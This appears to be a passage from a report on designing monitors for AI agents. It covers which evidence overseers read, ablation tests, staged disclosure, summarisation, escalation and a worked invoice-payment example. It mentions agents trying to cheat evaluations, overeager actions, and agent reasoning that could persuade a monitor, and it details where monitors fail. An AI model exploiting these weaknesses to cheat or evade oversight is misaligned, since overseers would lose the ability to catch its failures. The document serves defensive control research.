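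Evidence most needs checking when the overseer will treat it as settled. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight monitors 237 worked solutions to hard physics problems, written by three leading models, and asked them to find the first false step. The errors were the models' own. Telling the monitors the correct final answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. But when seven of them received a wrong answer that agreed with a faulty solution, they flagged those solutions 39 percentage points less often than with no answer. In 98 of 177 cases where a monitor had earlier found the exact error, it now accepted the solution. Wrong reference answers also occur by accident. The researchers found them for 16 of the 99 published problems they examined closely.

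Which evidence is relevant depends on the verdict the overseer has to reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading an agent's reasoning for signs that it tried to cheat an evaluation, because the finished code and the action record may not show them. It advises against using the reasoning to decide whether to accept the code. An agent can intend to cheat but fail, or have good intentions and still write a bad program.

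The cost of reading evidence can differ greatly between channels. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, which describes a commercial monitor for coding agents, reports that tool results make up most of the text in a session. Removing them made the monitor much cheaper and faster but slightly less accurate.

### Testing the choice

These questions produce a shortlist, but an operator still has to run ablations to choose from it, because experienced developers have reached opposite conclusions. Apollo Research found that showing the monitor more of the session almost always helped and that removing the agent's messages made verdicts worse, but Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code did worse with a fuller record. Apollo gives no figures for its comparison either. The two companies used different models and instructions, and Apollo inserted attacks into sessions, whereas Anthropic used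 real overeager actions, so another operator can't tell which result would apply to its own monitor.

A practical way to build test cases is to insert a known failure into a real session, since the original can serve as the sound version for comparison. But a monitor should not be able to detect the insertion from a superficial pattern. In an early version of Xu's leak test, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the question. Two leading language models had approved all 40 parts of that version before a simple count revealed the pattern. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings.

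Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) is a good example to follow for an ablation, although it removed parts of the monitor's instructions rather than evidence. Three models rated 1,094 sessions for severity from 1 to 10. The researchers first estimated that the average error could move by about 0.04 points by chance. They then removed eight parts of the instructions one at a time, and five of the removals changed the error by no more than that. Removing the written reasoning steps increased the error most, adding 0.25 points to an average of about 1.

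Removing four of the seemingly unimportant sections separately changed the error by amounts that sum to −0.05, but removing all four together raised it by 0.06. An operator should therefore test the final combination of channels as well as each channel. Apollo also warns that its "true" ratings came from other models with similar instructions, so the test may favour monitors that resemble those models.

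The right way to score a monitor depends on how its verdicts will be used. Apollo Research points out elsewhere that if people will read only the 50 worst sessions, the monitor only has to rank sessions correctly. If every score above 8 triggers a review, the scores must be accurate. A monitor that decides what to block or allow should be judged by the total harm from its misses and false alarms.

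The best evidence to show an overseer can change when the monitor or the agent is replaced. Xu's comparison of two runs also worked for detecting whether an assistant adjusts its verdict to a user's stated opinion, averaging 83.9% balanced accuracy. But individual monitors ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o scored lower with the comparison rule (89%) than without it (99%). It makes sense to repeat the ablations whenever the monitor changes, and also when the agent changes, since a new agent may write less informative reasoning.

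### An agent that pays invoices

In an invented example, an agent pays a company's suppliers. A monitor decides whether to release each payment or hold it for a member of staff. A payment is sound if it sends the right amount to the right account, for something the company ordered and hasn't yet paid for.

| Channel | Who wrote it | How to check it | Bearing on the question | Reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
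| Proposed payment | The agent | The payment software logs it | Essential | Low |
| Order and supplier's account details | Purchasing staff | Against signed records | Essential | Low |
| Invoice | The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier | Against the order | High | Medium |
| Agent's explanation | The agent | By redoing the work | Mostly repeats the other channels | Low |
| Session log | All of them | In part | A few lines matter | High |

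The first two channels are clearly necessary. The company tests the others on 500 flawed payments, each paired with a matching sound payment. It expects 1% of real payments to be flawed, and estimates that a missed flaw costs 1,000 euros and a false alarm costs 10 euros in staff time. The last two columns show the result for 10,000 real payments.

| What the monitor reads | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts | Cost of errors |
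|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, order and account details | 80% | 4% | 9,584 | €23,960 |
| The same, plus the agent's explanation | 74% | 3% | 9,677 | €28,970 |
| The same, plus the invoice | 90% | 6% | 9,396 | €15,940 |
| The same, plus the invoice and the log | 91% | 12% | 8,803 | €20,880 |

The company would add the agent's explanation, the most expensive choice, if it chose evidence by accuracy, and the log if it chose by catch rate. Adding only the invoice is the cheapest option, and the false-alarm rate would have to exceed 14% before the company did better without it.

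The company then looks at each kind of flaw. Of the 500 flawed payments, 50 were for invoices the company had already paid. The monitor caught 15 of these with the invoice alone and 40 when it also had the log, because the log mentioned the earlier payment. Of the other 450, it caught 435 with the invoice alone and 415 when it also had the log. So the log contains one useful fact among a lot of distracting material. The payment software can supply that fact by searching for earlier payments and adding one line to what the monitor reads, much as Claude Code checks for uncommitted changes. The company would test this version before using it.

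The explanation could still be useful. If the monitor holds a payment, the staff member reviewing it may want to know what the agent was trying to do.

### Separate judges and staged disclosure

Separate judges can assess an agent's reasoning and its actions, so that the reasoning is used but doesn't influence the verdict on the actions. *CoT Red-Handed* proposes a monitor that scores the two independently.

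Combining the verdicts is a problem much like Xu's choice of channels. Suppose one judge reads the actions and catches 80% of flaws with 5% false alarms, and another reads the reasoning and catches 40%, also with 5% false alarms. If their errors are independent and either judge can block, together they catch 88% with just under 10% false alarms, and informedness rises from 0.75 to 0.78. If the second judge's false-alarm rate were 10%, informedness would fall to about 0.74. Real judges often make the same mistakes, especially if they use the same model, so the second judge may add less.

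The judges should not see each other's scores before giving their own. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seeing earlier scores makes AI judges less independent, just as an arbitrary number can pull people's estimates towards it. Letting monitors confer may also add little. According to Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), combining several monitors' results has so far worked better than having two monitors argue in front of a third. Apollo calls these results early and gives no figures.

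In staged disclosure, one judge commits to a verdict before seeing the rest of the evidence, as in sequential unmasking. Yeadon and colleagues tried this by having monitors judge each solution, then showing them the correct final answer and letting them revise. The monitors located the first error exactly in 42% of flawed solutions, compared with 38% when they had the answer from the start and 26% when they never saw it.

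In the second stage, monitors flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had first accepted, but only 18% of the accepted solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Seeing the answer also made them withdraw some correct flags. An operator who uses stages should therefore keep the first verdict and treat a withdrawn flag as a possible reason for review.

Monitors did slightly worse when they saw a solution one step at a time and had to judge each step before seeing the next. Their balanced accuracy was 0.614, compared with 0.637 when they read the whole solution. The missing context may not be the cause, because they also had to give many more verdicts per solution, each of which could be a false alarm.

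### Summaries, excerpts and escalation

Some records have to be shortened before any of this is possible. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looked for misuse after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. One model call summarized each interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the original could run to hundreds of thousands. Another combined hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report that cited representative interactions. Such a report can reveal harm that no single interaction shows, such as a scheme to defraud advertisers through thousands of requests to click a button, any one of which could pass for part of a software test.

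Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. These figures include summaries with minor faults. The reports on users are harder to check. If a reviewer agreed that a report suggested misuse, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. That is a good test of whether suspicious reports are right, but it can't reveal misuse by a user whose report looked innocent.

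A model can pick out passages for the overseer instead of summarising the record. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* tested a method in which one model reads the whole record and selects excerpts, and a second model judges from only those excerpts and a description of the task. Some form of filtering beat showing the monitor everything in seven of eight combinations of monitor and test setting. Showing only the actions was never the best option and was the worst in five of the eight. In one set of coding tests, excerpts raised the catch rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next best method, with false alarms held at 1%. Excerpts helped less in a setting with longer tasks, because the first model often failed to select the most suspicious passages. The researchers don't yet recommend the method for practical use.

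Both methods rely on a model to decide what matters. Sun and colleagues avoid this by organising sessions with ordinary software, which groups the material by fixed rules. Several of the gains on real coding sessions were small, however. Reorganising a record doesn't make it much shorter, so this method suits records that a monitor can still read in full.

Releasing more evidence only when a case is escalated saves the most reading. In Apollo's commercial monitor, fixed rules settle 55% of actions, and a cheap model reviews the rest, escalating about 6% of all actions to a stronger model for a decision. Apollo reports that this setup catches 93% of severe failures and blocks no harmless actions in its synthetic tests, and that it adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running the agent. An operator could release evidence in the same way, showing the agent's reasoning only to the last stage so that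 it can't persuade an earlier stage to let the case through.

### Rare harms, averages and accountability

Any filter can remove the one line that matters, and the operator may not have known to look for it. Xu's narrow comparison, for example, missed nearly every leak outside the chosen field. Broad instructions help a little. Anthropic's summariser was told to flag any obvious harm, listed or not, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list.

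Operators can also give a random sample of cases to an overseer who sees all the evidence. This finds common failures quickly, but rare ones take much more reading. If one in every 1,000 sessions that passed the filter contains a hidden harm, someone would have to read about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one, assuming they recognise it. For rarer harms, inserted test cases are probably the only practical check, and they cover only harms that somebody has thought of.

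Averages can hide the same problem. Yeadon and colleagues' monitors seemed much better at checking reasoning when they knew the right answer, but nearly all the improvement came from solutions whose answers were wrong. On solutions with correct answers, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888 overall without catching any solution that reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning. The study had just 24 such solutions, so it can't rule out a modest benefit or some harm.

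In Apollo's experiment with instructions, one shortened version raised the average error by only 0.06 points, but it raised the error for exposed passwords and keys by 0.36 and lowered the error for ignored instructions by 0.15. A company that cares most about passwords should reject that version whatever the average. Setting a minimum catch rate for each serious harm prevents a gain in one category from making up for a loss in another, but it requires a larger test set because each category needs enough cases of its own.

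An operator who withholds evidence from an overseer can still store the full record and log what each overseer read. This weakens the objection that nobody can fairly answer for a verdict if they couldn't see the evidence, which would be decisive if the evidence were destroyed. After a failure, an investigator could use Xu's division to check whether the evidence was missing, the overseer lacked some background fact, or the overseer overlooked what was there. Stored records create privacy risks, which is why Anthropic puts the same access limits on its summaries as on the original conversations.

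Outsiders need information too, and GovAI recommends that companies report what share of their models' output they monitor, what share of test attacks reach human reviewers, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. Outsiders could use these figures to spot a filter that loses too many cases, but not to learn which evidence it removed. Companies could also list what each stage reads, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for their coding agents.

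A stored record may not be enough for a reviewer who is personally responsible for the decision, such as the employee who releases a held payment. They should be able to open the rest of the file before the decision becomes final. Asking them to record a first verdict before they open it preserves most of the benefit of withholding it. The company could also log what reviewers open and what they then change, to learn which evidence they use.
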